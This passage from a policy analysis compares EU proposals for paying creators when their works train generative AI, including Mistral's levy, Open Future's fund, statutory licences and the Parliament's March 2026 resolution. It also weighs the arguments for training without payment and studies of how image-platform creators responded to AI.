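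Creators who are paid only from a model's revenue bear some of the risk that it fails. Publishers that supplied articles to the Dutch language model GPT-NL receive half of its licence revenue and nothing upfront. The blog post *GPT-NL respects copyright* describes their share as "50% of next to nothing" if the model cannot compete. The post recommends a levy on all commercial models trained on publicly available content. This would collect money from successful models regardless of who built them, including companies that would never agree to a licence. In exchange, creators would give up the right to refuse any particular company. Whether they would benefit depends on the rate, because a tiny share of every company's revenue can still be less than the payment from a good contract with one company.

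Foreign companies are also easier to charge for their sales in the EU than for their copying. Copyright law applies territory by territory, and a company that trains in the United States may make none of its copies in the EU. Szpunar examines whether EU copyright law can protect works against such training, but a charge on EU sales can apply either way.

A levy also requires less record-keeping. Open Future points out that the law could presume that a company had trained on protected works, so the company would not have to report them one by one. This would make the money easier to collect but harder to divide, because nobody would know whose works the company had used.

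### From Mistral's levy to a European fund

Parliament discussed a charge on AI revenue before supporting voluntary licensing. In July 2025 Axel Voss, the member responsible for its report on copyright and AI, proposed a flat fee on the global revenue of generative AI companies as an interim measure. Open Future welcomed his concern for payment but objected that the draft left basic questions unanswered, including whose revenue the fee would apply to and which activities it would cover.

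Ten days after Parliament adopted its resolution, Arthur Mensch, the head of the French language model developer Mistral, offered to pay a levy. In his Financial Times article *AI companies should pay a content levy in Europe*, he complained that American and Chinese companies train on European content under permissive copyright rules or none at all, while European developers face a fragmented legal environment. AFP reported that he proposed a levy on revenue that would reflect companies' use of publicly available online content. Foreign companies would also have to pay, according to ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy*.

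Tech.eu's *AI model giants should pay a levy to operate in Europe* (2026) reports that Mensch believes the levy would give developers legal certainty and that creators would benefit from the money. Mistral has an interest in this exchange because the levy would remove a legal risk from its own training and would also apply to its larger American rivals.

The proceeds would go into a central European fund that invests in new content and supports the cultural sector. This fits Peukert's view that payment should produce new work, but it gives little to an illustrator who wants to be paid for drawings that Mistral has already used. She would presumably have to apply to the fund with a new project, and the use of her drawings in training might not improve her chances.

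In the first reactions in France, Sacem, the French collecting society for music authors, cautiously welcomed Mistral's plan, while producers preferred voluntary licences, according to Torregano (2026), in *Mistral Proposes a Fund for Culture*. Torregano compares the plan to an innovation fund that Google proposed in 2013 under pressure from rightsholders. European Business Magazine's *Mistral Wants to Pay Europe for Its Content* is more critical, because creators would give up negotiated fees and the ability to refuse permission in exchange for money from a fund. The rates given in press reports range from 1% to 5% of revenue, and Mistral calls the plan a starting point for discussion.

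Open Future published a more detailed mechanism on 10 November 2026, after consulting Mistral and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs, among others. A company would have to pay once it commercially supplied access on the EU market to an AI model trained on publicly available content. This would apply wherever the company was based and wherever the model was trained. Research would be exempt, as would developing a model and releasing it under an open-source licence, but anyone who supplied such a model commercially would have to pay.

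Under Open Future's plan, a company would pay a percentage of its EU revenue from supplying model access. This revenue is easy to measure for a company that sells chatbot subscriptions, but harder for one that builds its own model into a search engine at no extra charge. The plan includes a category of "deemed model access", presumably for such cases, but leaves open how to measure it.

All payments would go into a single EU-level fund. In exchange, opt-outs under Article 4 would no longer apply to training on publicly available content. An illustrator's reservation on her public website would have no effect on AI training, even if she used the right signal and the crawler read it correctly.

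The mechanism would not cover content behind a paywall or another access control, which its owners could continue to license. It would also exclude retrieval-augmented generation, in which a chatbot looks up current web pages to answer a question, so publishers could still negotiate over that use. Open Future presents access control as the way for rightsholders to keep control, but this suits a newspaper with subscribers far better than an illustrator who needs an open portfolio to find clients.

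Creators and other rightsholders would receive the larger part of the fund through collecting societies, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers. They would have a statutory claim that they could not waive and could exercise only through a society. A fixed and "significant" share would go to libraries, archives, museums, open knowledge projects and public service media. The argument for including them is that models also learn from public-domain and openly licensed material, for which there is often nobody who can negotiate a fee. Their share would come out of the same fund as the creators' share, and Open Future has not settled how large it should be.

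The mechanism provides more firmly for individual creators than Open Future's earlier work did. *Beyond AI and copyright* (Keller, 2025), the organisation's June 2025 white paper, concentrated on funding the information ecosystem as a whole rather than on individual creators' rights.

The table compares the five main proposals.

| Proposal | What triggers payment? | Who pays, and on what base? | Can creators refuse? | Who receives the money? | Do authors have a protected share? |
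|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucchi | Training a generative model on protected works | AI providers, according to scale of use, kind of works and the model's commercial value | Unclear, because the model clause mentions opt-outs | Authors and other rightsholders, through collecting societies | The claim is unwaivable, but no part is reserved for authors |
| Geiger and Iaia | Commercial training on protected works | AI providers, who owe a fair share for the use | No | Authors | Geiger wants authors paid directly |
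| Senftleben | Supply of a system whose output can replace human work | AI providers, from revenue in the literary and artistic field | No | Social and cultural funds of collecting societies | No individual claim in the draft rule |
| Mistral | Commercial supply of AI models in Europe | All commercial providers, from revenue | No, for content freely accessible online | A European fund for new content and the cultural sector | No individual claim |
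| Open Future | Commercial supply of model access in the EU | Suppliers, from EU revenue for model access | Only by placing content behind access controls | Creators and rightsholders, plus public institutions and open projects | Unwaivable claim and a guaranteed share for authors and performers |

### What an unwaivable claim protects

An illustrator who draws an advertising campaign for a drinks company might sign a contract that transfers all her rights. If an AI company later has to pay for training on the drawings, the drinks company could collect the money as owner of the rights. An unwaivable claim to payment is meant to prevent this, because the illustrator could not give it up by contract.

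This works only if the law gives the claim to the illustrator. Lucchi wants authors to benefit, but under the model clause the money goes to "the relevant rightsholders". Here that could be the drinks company, whose claim would then be as unwaivable as hers. Lucchi also cites Article 18 of the 2019 Directive, which entitles authors to appropriate and proportionate remuneration when they license or transfer their rights. The illustrator would have to rely on it against her own client, whom she may want to work for again.

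The artist's resale right, another of Lucchi's precedents, is better protected. Artists receive a share of the price when a dealer or auction house resells their work, and EU law prevents them from waiving that right or transferring it during their lifetime. A similar rule for AI training would let an illustrator keep her claim to payment after selling her drawings and their copyright. Open Future's guaranteed share for authors and performers would serve the same purpose, but its value depends on a percentage that nobody has yet proposed. Even a well-protected claim may not raise her income by the full payment, because clients who expect her to receive it could offer lower fees.

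Senftleben models his draft rule on a right that performers already have. EU law requires a radio station that plays a commercial recording to make a single equitable payment, which performers and record producers share. Senftleben keeps the single payment but replaces the shares with contributions to the social and cultural funds of collecting societies. A session musician would therefore have no legal claim to part of the AI payment, even if they have one to part of the radio payment.

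Senftleben defends this by citing a judgment on Austria's private copying levy, a charge on blank media and devices that compensates rightsholders for home copying. Austrian law sent half of the proceeds to social and cultural institutions. The Court of Justice accepted this because the harm to each author was hard to calculate, but it required the institutions to benefit the people entitled to compensation and to treat foreigners and nationals alike. Senftleben sees the same difficulty with AI because hardly anyone can work out what one author's books contributed to a model or how much income the author lost because of it.

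The judgment supports paying part of the money indirectly, whereas the draft rule sends all of it to the funds. Elsewhere in the article, Senftleben is more flexible. He suggests that societies could divide some of the revenue by genre, perhaps according to how often users mention each genre in their prompts. If many people asked for crime stories, crime writers would get a larger share.

The American legal scholar Pamela Samuelson doubts that such schemes would help individual creators much. Training data contain billions of works, so administrative costs could use up much of the revenue, and each creator would probably receive very little. She also fears that several countries' schemes together could make AI development too expensive, especially for small companies. Senftleben replies that a lump-sum system does not require valuing each work. Societies could add the AI money to payments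 they already make to their members, at little extra cost. This answers the objection about administration, but it does not increase individual payments, and it helps only creators who belong to a society.

A small sum may achieve more as a cultural fund's grant for one book than as a few euros for each of a thousand writers. Senftleben also prefers such funds to public arts funding, because creators would decide through their own societies how to spend the money, without depending on the government. But a writer whose project the fund rejected would receive nothing, however often AI companies had used her earlier books.

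### A levy without a remuneration right

Creative Commons goes further and asks for a levy without any remuneration right. The money would go to a fund for the "open information ecosystem". Its submission to the Commission gives no reasons, but a likely one is that many people publish under Creative Commons licences because they want others to use their work for free. An unwaivable right would attach a charge to that use even if they didn't want one.

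Individual claims also leave out contributors who hold no copyright. Bot Populi's *Who pays for the commons* makes this criticism of an Indian government working paper from December 2025, which proposes a mandatory payment linked to AI revenue. Under the proposal, collecting societies would distribute the money to registered rightsholders, and projects in the wider information commons, such as Wikipedia, would receive nothing. A general fund could support these projects as well as unregistered creators.

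If the EU adopted a levy without a remuneration right, an illustrator could not demand payment for the use of her drawings in AI training, or go to court if none arrived. Whoever ran the fund that distributed the levy would decide whether to support illustration at all. In an ecosystem fund, much of the money might go to archives and open databases, which would benefit her only indirectly.

Creative Commons wants to make opt-outs work better, so an illustrator would probably keep hers under its approach. Mistral and Open Future would end opt-outs for publicly available content. If she cares most about keeping her drawings out of AI models, she might therefore prefer the Creative Commons approach, although it doesn't guarantee her any payment.

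## The case for consent and negotiated prices

Few of the organisations that answered the Commission support payment without permission. Open Future's *Squaring the Copyright and AI Circle* (2026) found that only seven of the 432 replies to the call for evidence that closed in June favoured a levy, including Open Future's own. By comparison, 125 preferred direct licensing, 76 collective licensing and 49 prior consent. The figures are approximate because a language model sorted the replies, but the gap between the levy and the other options is wide. Most organised rightsholders want to keep the right to refuse and to negotiate the price.

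### What the right to refuse is worth

Some creators would turn down any fee, but a statutory licence does not let them refuse. Initiative Urheberrecht's *Call for Evidence on EU Copyright Rules* (2026), a submission from an alliance of 44 German authors' and performers' organisations, reports that objection in principle to AI use is widespread among illustrators and composers. SAA, the umbrella body for screenwriters' and directors' collecting societies, asks lawmakers in its *Call for evidence on EU copyright rules* (2026) to leave room for authors who, on ethical grounds, do not want to be associated with AI.

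The right to refuse also matters to creators who want to sell. Suppose a society's catalogue would earn an AI company an extra €10 million a year. If the society can withhold the catalogue, the company gains from a deal at any price below €10 million, and the society can hold out for a good part of that sum. If the law grants permission for €1 million, the company has no reason to pay more. FSE (2026), the European screenwriters' federation, made this point at a meeting in Parliament, saying that authors and their societies must be able to use their right when companies deliberately offer too little. Peukert considers the loss of this bargaining power an advantage because lower royalties keep AI cheap for users.

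Refusal gives creators more bargaining power when an AI company has greater need of their works. A collecting society that withholds most of a country's songs leaves a large gap in a music model's training data, but a company can easily do without one illustrator's drawings. Her refusal has commercial value mainly when a society can refuse on behalf of thousands of illustrators at once.

Negotiation also lets prices differ between fields. Initiative Urheberrecht describes translators who now correct machine output at reduced rates, performers who fear synthetic copies of their voices, and journalists whose publishers lose readers to chatbots. A single rate would suit few of them, though a public authority could also set a separate rate for each field. Initiative Urheberrecht wants collecting societies and AI companies to negotiate tariffs under which fees rise with the amount of human work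 a service displaces.

Large rightsholders also fear that a rate set by law would become a ceiling. After reports that Australia's government was considering similar schemes, News/Media Alliance (2026) published a joint letter from rightsholders warning the prime minister that a statutory pool would devalue negotiated payments and destroy the market for voluntary licences. Digital Creators Coalition (2026), whose members represent both individual creators and large companies, predicted that creators would receive a "miniscule fraction" of what their work is worth. The coalition acknowledged that no legislative text existed, so it could not have known the rate.

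The fear that a statutory rate would cap prices is plausible for works on the open web, since a company that can use the legal rate will not pay more for the same permission. It might still pay extra for material the licence does not supply, such as a newspaper's paywalled archive or a film studio's original files, but most of this material belongs to large rightsholders. An independent illustrator has less of it to sell. If no AI company has ever made her an offer, though, she would give up only the chance of a better deal later.

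### The resolution of March 2026

Parliament sided with the supporters of consent on 10 March 2026, by 460 votes to 71 with 88 abstentions. Szczepanski (2026) points out in *AI and copyright* that the text it adopted has no direct legislative force. It is meant to guide the Commission.

The European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026) rejects the use of works without consent and at a price set by law, the two features of a statutory licence. Under paragraph 19, rightsholders must remain free to decide whether to license their works to generative AI and to set the price. In paragraph 21, Parliament opposes any "global licence", presumably one covering all works at once, that would allow training in exchange for a flat-rate payment. It wants rightsholders, or organisations acting for them, to negotiate the value with AI companies in good faith. In the same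 paragraph, it asks the Commission to look for a way to pay for past use.

Parliament proposes an alternative in paragraph 9: voluntary collective licences, one for each sector where that makes sense. The Commission would help set them up in consultation with collecting societies and would ensure that individual creators and small businesses could take part. Anyone could still refuse. However, the paragraph does not require AI companies to buy a licence, so an illustrators' society would still have to find a company willing to sign.

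The EU Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO), which registers EU trade marks and designs, would do much of the practical work. Paragraph 10 proposes that it manage a list of works whose owners have excluded them from training, in a few standard machine-readable formats. Earlier refusals would remain valid. Under paragraph 11, the EUIPO would also support the licensing process in each sector.

The preamble also suggests that the EUIPO could notify people when companies have used their works, which could matter more to independent creators. An illustrator would then learn about the use without searching for it. These notices would require far more detail than companies publish today, so Parliament asks for an itemised list of every protected work used in training.

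If a company does not meet these transparency duties, under paragraph 24 courts would presume that it used the protected works in question unless the company proved otherwise. If the rightsholder won, the company would also pay her reasonable legal costs.

The resolution emphasises control but keeps something close to the present opt-out for training. Paragraph 5 bases control on an effective way to exclude content. Paragraph 6 requires express consent only for later uses, such as chatbots that look up current articles, and mainly concerns the press. Parliament asks for the law on training to be clarified, but not for Article 4 to be repealed. If the judges agree with Szpunar that Article 4 covers training, companies could therefore continue to use works for free when their rightsholders have not opted out.

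Parliament's resolution lists Lucchi's study among its sources. The European Parliament's *Amendments 1* (2025) show that Axel Voss, who drafted the report, proposed the reference with two colleagues in September 2025. Like Lucchi, Parliament is dissatisfied with the opt-out, but it wants rightsholders to keep the right to consent or refuse permanently, whereas Lucchi would eventually replace consent with an unwaivable claim to payment. Peukert's study, which came out three months after those amendments, is not among the sources.

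### Whose consent?

Creators' organisations welcomed the vote. ECSA (2026), which represents composers and songwriters, praised the "overwhelming majority", and Screen Daily reported that the European directors' and screenwriters' bodies wanted the Commission to act without delay. But creators and large rightsholders want somewhat different things, because the right to refuse belongs to whoever controls the copyright, often a publisher, producer or label.

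According to Initiative Urheberrecht, many actors, journalists and film authors have already transferred their rights under standard contracts, so they cannot grant or withhold an AI licence. It also says that translators depend on publishers to reserve their rights, and that stock-photo platforms have changed their terms to allow or forbid AI training without renegotiating what they pay photographers. A stronger right to refuse would help these platforms negotiate with AI companies, but the photographers' share would still depend on the platforms.

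Songwriters have raised the same complaint against their own industry. They want a say before a company that controls their music licenses it for AI. Cunningham (2026), in *AIM Ireland and other Industry bodies call for consent*, reports that 29 organisations from around the world signed a letter asking for artists' consent to AI deals.

Existing deals also leave out many rightsholders. GESAC (2026), the association of European authors' societies, complains that the few licences are mostly with major rightsholders and do not pay European authors and composers. According to the European Federation of Journalists' *EFJ welcomes European Parliament’s call for an EU regulatory framework* (2026), AI companies pass over small news outlets and the media of entire countries. The federation wants prior authorisation and fair pay for journalists, both managed by collecting societies.

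Writers take the firmest line. *8 Demands for a sustainable future of Authors' Right* (2026), from the European Writers' Council, a federation of book authors' organisations, rejects mandatory licensing and any further exception for AI. It also calls for changes to EU competition law so that authors' associations can publicly advise on contracts and fees. Self-employed writers have difficulty negotiating prices together because they count as businesses and risk breaking the rules against price-fixing if they agree on a minimum fee for AI training. A large publisher can set one price for its whole catalogue without that risk.

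SAA is much more flexible. It would accept an extended collective licence, mandatory collective management, a duty to conclude licences or a statutory remuneration right. Its conditions are that the money reaches authors and that those who object can keep their works out. It wants companies to pay for each round of training and then at regular intervals while the model is in use. Screenwriters and directors have particular reason to be open to a statutory right because many sell their rights for a lump sum and have little left to negotiate with.

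Initiative Urheberrecht would keep individual licensing as the rule wherever it is practicable, but would also give authors and performers an unwaivable claim to payment, on top of any licence fee and regardless of who owns the copyright. The alliance opposes a single lump sum for training because a model may generate revenue for years afterwards.

Independent music publishers are between creators and large rightsholders. IMPF (2026), their global trade body, wants AI companies to buy licences. It opposes contracts that pay a songwriter only once, though it accepts that they can be convenient in areas such as production music. It represents businesses with 26.3% of the world's music publishing market, and a songwriter signed to one of them already has someone to bargain for her. On 30 September, IMPF and IMPEL, a licensing body for independent publishers, issued a joint declaration on fair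 licences for generative AI models (Schlinger, 2026, *IMPEL und IMPF machen sich für Gleichberechtigung bei KI-Vergütung stark*).

| Organisation | Whom it represents | Preferred arrangement | Would it accept a right to payment without consent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Writers' Council | Book authors | Voluntary licences | No |
| European Federation of Journalists | Journalists | Prior authorisation, managed by societies | Does not propose one |
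| GESAC | Authors' societies in all the arts | Licences through societies | Open to new rights, but rejects new exceptions |
| IMPF | Independent music publishers | Voluntary licences | Does not propose one |
| Initiative Urheberrecht | German authors and performers, including visual artists | Individual licences plus a claim to payment | Yes, as an addition to licensing |
| SAA | Screenwriters' and directors' societies | Any system that pays authors | Yes, if authors can keep their works out |

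These positions all date from the first half of 2026, before the Commission's targeted consultation. In its submission to that consultation, Creative Commons supports voluntary licensing tools and wants people to be able to attach conditions to access, while protecting uses in the public interest. Open Future responds to the case for licensing by arguing that even a well-functioning market could not cover most of the content companies train their models on.

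None of this shows what individual creators would choose. Only 23 of the 432 replies in Open Future's count came from private citizens, and most of those were about something else. Surveys are also scarce. Screenrights, an Australian collecting society for film and television, cites a survey of its members in support of extended collective licensing. The result is hard to interpret without the number of respondents and the wording of the question, and people who have already joined a society may be more willing than others to have a society license their work.

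Almost every creator will say yes if a European survey asks whether companies should seek permission and pay. A more useful question would make creators choose between a small guaranteed fee with no right to refuse and a right to refuse with no guaranteed income.

### Refusing without proof or a lawyer

The photographer Robert Kneschke's lawsuit, which Initiative Urheberrecht describes in its submission, shows how hard it is for one person to enforce a refusal. Kneschke offered a picture through a stock agency whose terms prohibited automated downloads. LAION, a German non-profit association, downloaded the picture for a dataset of 5.85 billion captioned images, which developers later used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion.

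A Hamburg court dismissed Kneschke's claim in September 2024 because it considered LAION's work scientific research, for which there is no opt-out. In December 2025 the appeal court agreed and added that the commercial exception also applied. The agency had written its prohibition in ordinary language, which the court did not consider machine-readable by the standards of 2021. Kneschke appealed again with the support of VG Bild-Kunst, the German collecting society for visual artists, and the Federal Court of Justice scheduled a hearing for 3 September 2026.

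LAION distributed its dataset openly, so Kneschke knew it had used his picture. Most AI companies do not publish their datasets. GESAC calls it "practically impossible" to prove infringement without transparency. A creator can try to get a model to reproduce her work, but SAA points out that companies now filter their output and that a model may have been trained on a film without ever producing a recognisable scene from it. IMPF adds that so many parties handle the datasets that publishers cannot check whether anyone has respected an opt-out.

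Rightsholders reply that the remedy is transparency, backed by a presumption of use. Open Future counted 185 submissions in favour of AI companies disclosing each work they use, and only 13 in favour of general summaries. If a company published a full list, an illustrator could look up her drawings. If it refused, a court would presume that it had used them, and the company would have to open its records to prove otherwise.

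The proposals differ in how easily a creator could invoke the presumption. Parliament's version would apply whenever a company failed to meet its transparency duties in full. SAA would also require that the company had refused to answer a request for information, and that there was some minimum evidence it had used works of the same type. GESAC would apply the presumption to companies that are not transparent enough and also to those that refuse to cooperate with collecting societies and "main rightholders". Under GESAC's version, an illustrator who doesn't belong to a collecting society could rely only on the lack of transparency, because companies would have no duty to cooperate with her.

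A presumption of use would solve the problem of proof but would not make the use illegal. Kneschke lost even though it was established that LAION had copied his picture. As long as Article 4 covers training, an illustrator must also show that she opted out validly and in time. The rightsholders' answer is therefore complete only if training requires permission from the start. Open Future counts 72 submissions in favour of requiring it by excluding generative AI from the exception. Another 105 are in favour of keeping the exception and making the opt-out enforceable, but creators would still have to reserve their rights correctly.

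The cost of going to court is another obstacle. Parliament would make the company pay the illustrator's costs if she won, but she would need money to start the case and would bear the risk of losing. The damages for a few hundred drawings might not justify that risk. A collecting society can spread the risk over many members, and paragraph 24 expressly covers cases brought by organisations that represent rightsholders.

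An independent illustrator might also benefit from other people's lawsuits. IMPF reports that legal action has become the main reason AI companies seek licences, and a presumption would make lawsuits more threatening. But a company trying to avoid lawsuits will first make deals with the publishers and societies most likely to sue it. An illustrator outside those groups gains only if the resulting licence is open to her, as Parliament wants its sector licences to be.

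The European Commission has not adopted the presumption. In its reply to the resolution, it committed only to exploring "complementary mechanisms" that would help rightsholders get the information they need to license and enforce their rights.

Initiative Urheberrecht's proposed claim to payment would help creators who need payment sooner. AI companies would have to pay while they used the works, but the payment would not count as a licence. An illustrator could therefore receive her share without knowing which company had used her drawings, and she could still opt out or challenge the use in court. AI companies would have less reason to support this than the levy Mistral offered in exchange for legal certainty, because they would pay for training and could still be sued for it.

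## The case for training without payment

Technology companies, think tanks and some economists want to keep the present exception or widen it. They argue that training takes nothing from creators that copyright should protect, and that any harm comes later, when an AI system produces something too close to an existing work. They also expect that requiring payment would raise costs for developers and users and leave Europe with AI models that work poorly in its languages.

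### Patterns and copies

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, distinguishes between training and output throughout its June 2026 *Comments to European Commission Regarding the Copyright Environment in Europe*. It describes training as extracting statistical patterns from a very large number of works, much as a person learns by reading. A model that has processed ten thousand crime novels picks up how such stories tend to go, but it does not put any of the novels on sale. How far models also memorise works is disputed.

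ITIF takes a stricter view of output than of training. A chatbot may take away a newspaper's audience if it fetches that morning's article and gives readers much the same text without sending them to the newspaper. ITIF considers this harm real and growing, and wants courts and regulators to apply existing copyright law to it. It opposes any new rule on output that would also restrict training.

In *The European Union is still caught in an AI copyright bind* (2025), published by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, the economist Bertin Martens proposes reading Article 4 widely enough to let AI systems learn from all legally accessible content, including pages they retrieve after training to answer a question. The law would then regulate only how closely the output may resemble the original. Martens compares this to patents, which anyone may read and build on, though only the holder may exploit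 the invention commercially.

The comparison with patents leaves out how much a patent holder gets in return. A patent holder can stop a rival who had the same idea independently, but an illustrator cannot stop anyone from drawing in her style. She may have no claim over new pictures that a generator produces in that style, even if she loses a commission to each one. DreamUp, an image generator that the art platform DeviantArt introduced in November 2022, could make three pictures in a minute for less than ten cents a prompt, according to *Hiding From Generative AI* (Lin, 2024).

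Policing output addresses copying but not competition. ITIF considers output harmful if it displaces the market for the original work, but an illustrator usually worries most about getting her next job. Peukert cites several studies in which demand for translation, writing and graphic design on freelance platforms fell after generative AI arrived, along with employment and earnings.

Supporters of the exception can fairly reply that copyright has never protected anyone from competition. A young illustrator who learned from an older one's drawings may undercut her and owes her nothing. If AI is different because of its speed and scale, that is a reason to compensate displaced workers, but it applies equally to a translator whose texts no company ever used. Senftleben's proposed levy on systems that can replace human work fits this reasoning better than a fee for copying does.

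### What payment would cost

Like Peukert, Martens thinks that deals with millions of rightsholders would cost too much to negotiate. In *The EU's false sense of isolationism in AI and copyright* (Kluwer Copyright Blog, 2025), he writes that collective licensing "only displaces that problem" from AI developers to intermediaries. A collecting society still has to find out which works a company used and what each was worth. ITIF likewise argues that nobody has a workable method of paying rightsholders in proportion to their contribution to a model.

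This is a strong objection to paying each creator exactly what her work contributed, but a weaker one to a lump sum, which a collecting society can divide by rougher measures such as publication or sales. Some of the money would then go to people whose works mattered little to the model, and others would be underpaid. That may be acceptable, but it undercuts the claim that each creator receives the value of her own work.

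CCIA Europe, an association of computing and internet companies, worries more about start-ups. Brussels Signal's *Tech industry sounds alarm over EP’s report on AI and copyright* reports that, after Parliament's vote in March 2026, the association warned that start-ups cannot afford long negotiations and that big publishers or collecting societies could price them out. It also spoke of a "compliance tax". The complaint about negotiations applies more to Parliament's preferred system than to a statutory licence, under which a start-up would pay the official rate without negotiating. If the charge were based on revenue, the start-up would pay nothing until it had sales, though it would still need to keep records and might later have to raise its prices.

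Peukert accepts higher prices in return for new works, but anyone who doubts that creators would produce more in response to the royalty would see no benefit to justify those prices.

The largest estimate of the economic stakes comes from *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief published in September by the Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank. Meta, which trains its own AI models, financed the research. Biga estimates that, compared with requiring companies to get permission for every work, an unrestricted exception would add €1.2 trillion to EU output up to 2035, and the present exception with opt-out would add €942bn. Biga describes the €258bn difference as the price of letting creators reserve their rights, but still recommends keeping the opt-out.

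These figures come from a comparison with a system that Biga assumes would substantially slow AI development because too many owners could each block the use of their works, a problem economists call the tragedy of the anticommons. They do not measure the cost of a statutory licence, under which no owner could block use. By Biga's reasoning, abolishing the opt-out might recover part of the €258bn, though the licence fee would offset some of the gain.

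Biga's other objections do apply to a statutory licence. European developers have invested on the basis of the current rules, and years of negotiation over new ones would leave them uncertain. They could also move to countries with looser rules. Peukert reports some evidence that these rules matter. In countries whose law permits text and data mining or something similar, research output, patents and new ventures grow about 0.5% faster than elsewhere. He warns that such a comparison cannot separate the effect of copyright law from that of other differences between countries. The comparison also concerns access to works, which a statutory licence would provide too.

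### Which languages would models lose?

If European works become expensive or legally risky, developers can train elsewhere and leave them out. ITIF considers this the most likely response to mandatory licensing, and expects models to represent European languages and cultures less well as a result. Martens thinks small language communities would suffer most. A model can lose thousands of English websites without much damage, but far less text exists in Estonian or Maltese, so each missing site matters more.

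The danger depends on what triggers payment. If a company pays for training on European works, as in Lucchi's scheme, it can save money by training on fewer of them. A charge on all AI revenue in the EU removes this incentive, because the company owes the same amount whether or not it uses Estonian novels. It could still avoid the charge by not selling in the EU, but it would lose its customers there. Unlike ITIF, Peukert argues that a statutory licence would help keep European works in training data. The argument about languages is stronger against a system of individual consent, where every refusal removes material.

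Martens also thinks that copyrighted training data are becoming less important, because newer reasoning models learn more from synthetic data generated by other AI models. If so, creators have a weaker claim to a large share of AI revenue. But Europe would also lose less by charging for their works, so this point is somewhat at odds with the warning about languages.

### What creators would get instead

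ITIF expects the revenue from mandatory licensing to go mainly to large collecting societies and media conglomerates, with little for individual creators, so it would rather let voluntary deals develop. But its examples of such deals are with news publishers, book publishers and music rightsholders, and an independent illustrator might receive even less from them. ITIF concedes that developers' willingness to pay for some data suggests the exception lets them take value from other works for free, and it asks the Commission to examine this tension.

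Training without payment would also give independent creators better AI tools, which some already benefit from. About 11% of the DeviantArt artists Lin studied had adopted AI, and the adopters who were already on the platform published 55% to 60% more works afterwards. Publishing more doesn't necessarily mean earning more, though, and artists who joined later with AI-made pictures received fewer downloads per work than established ones. Martens points out in Bruegel's *Why should EU copyright protection be reduced to realise the innovation benefits* that when people combine their own work with AI output, copyright in the human part in practice extends to the whole.

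Biga argues that charging AI companies too early could stifle the industry and so deprive creators of future income. This supports delaying payment rather than exempting AI companies permanently, and a charge on revenue already includes a delay because companies owe nothing until they earn revenue.

Creators who aren't paid would still benefit from an opt-out that works. ITIF acknowledges that individual photographers, authors and musicians often cannot afford to monitor AI companies or go to court. It proposes shared tools, perhaps under a collecting society or public body, that would let them opt individual works out of training, and a simple way to ask whether a company has trained on their works. However, ITIF would prefer that the law not restrict training, and that companies that voluntarily respect opt-outs be rewarded with protection from liability.

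CCIA Europe has reservations about opt-out signals attached to the work itself. Its AI policy lead, Boniface de Champris, argues in *Copyright & AI* (2026) that websites routinely strip metadata from files, that anyone can alter it, and that it does not reliably show who owns a picture. He wants to build on robots.txt and leave new standards to international bodies. The Commission had explored seven opt-out methods by September, and he considers none of them fit for purpose. Participants in the Commission's first workshop, in June, disagreed so widely that it postponed the second.

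The technical criticism is reasonable, but robots.txt suits people who run their own websites. An illustrator who shows her drawings on a portfolio platform usually cannot edit the platform's robots.txt file. If lawmakers kept the exception and relied only on robots.txt, many independent creators would have neither payment nor a practical way to refuse training on their work.

### Do creators carry on without payment?

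Training AI without paying creators does society little harm if they keep making new work anyway. The history of online piracy gives some reason to think they will. Lin cites research by the economist Joel Waldfogel, who found no significant change in the quality of new recorded music after the file-sharing service Napster appeared. Digital tools also made songs, books and films cheaper to produce, and the number produced rose enormously. But Napster's users copied existing songs rather than generating new ones to compete with them, and licensed services such as iTunes and Spotify later brought paying customers back.

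Several studies of image platforms offer more direct evidence. *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024) followed photographers on Unsplash, a free stock-photo platform that released 25,000 pictures for AI training in 2020. *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior* (Huang, Fu and Ghose, 2026) studied two Chinese art platforms with opposite policies on AI. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) used posts from Pixiv, an anime and manga art platform. Peukert's study for Parliament also reports work by Goldberg and Lam (2025) on a stock-photo platform that began to accept AI-generated pictures.

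| Study | What changed | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin | DeviantArt added an image generator | Digital artists with craft artists, none of them using AI | 21% fewer works on DeviantArt |
| Peukert and colleagues | Unsplash released pictures for AI training | Photographers in the dataset with similar ones outside it | About 40% fewer uploads |
| Huang and colleagues | Lofter added an image generator | Activity before and after | 40% to 50% fewer works in an early version of the study |
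| Huang and colleagues | Graffiti Kingdom banned AI art | Activity before and after | More activity |
| Goldberg and Lam | A platform admitted AI-generated pictures | Pictures made without AI, before and after | About 20% fewer |
| Kim and colleagues | A well-known image generator came out | Illustrators with comic artists on Pixiv | A significant fall for illustrators, a smaller effect on comic artists |

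Peukert writes in the Parliament study that the four older studies find similar effects, and puts the decline on Unsplash at roughly 20%. Lin puts it at 40%, as does *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*, an account from Esade, the business school of one of the Unsplash researchers. If new works fell by 40% instead of the 21.4% in Peukert's model, the threshold royalty would rise from about half of AI companies' revenue to about two-thirds, and the unpaid exception would look worse.

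Lin's figure is less certain than it looks. It comes from comparing 4,388 digital artists with only 559 craft artists, who make things like jewellery and dolls that an image generator cannot replace. With a different statistical method, the fall is 12% and no longer statistically significant. But some artists had deleted their accounts before Lin collected the data, so the true effect may be larger.

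### Withheld or never made?

Creators may upload less without producing less. Lin also followed 1,467 artists who posted on Instagram. Compared with the craft artists, the digital artists published about 24% fewer works on DeviantArt, but their Instagram output did not change significantly. Lin concludes that they made as much as before but withheld some of it from DeviantArt. Judging by likes and comments on Instagram, they did not withhold their best pieces in particular. Peukert's study for Parliament presents the 21% as a fall in production, but Lin found only a fall in uploads.

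The Unsplash photographers did not post more on Instagram either, which Esade takes as a sign that they had not simply moved there. It leaves open whether they took fewer photographs or kept more of them to themselves. An AI company that needs fresh data cannot use the photographs in either case. But the difference matters a great deal to a government deciding whether culture needs support, because a royalty that covers production costs would be the wrong remedy if the works already exist and their makers only want to keep them away from AI.

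### Money, anger or competition

Creators might withdraw because AI has cut their income, because they resent the use of their work, or because AI pictures make theirs harder to find. None of the studies measures these causes separately, and each remedy addresses only some of the causes.

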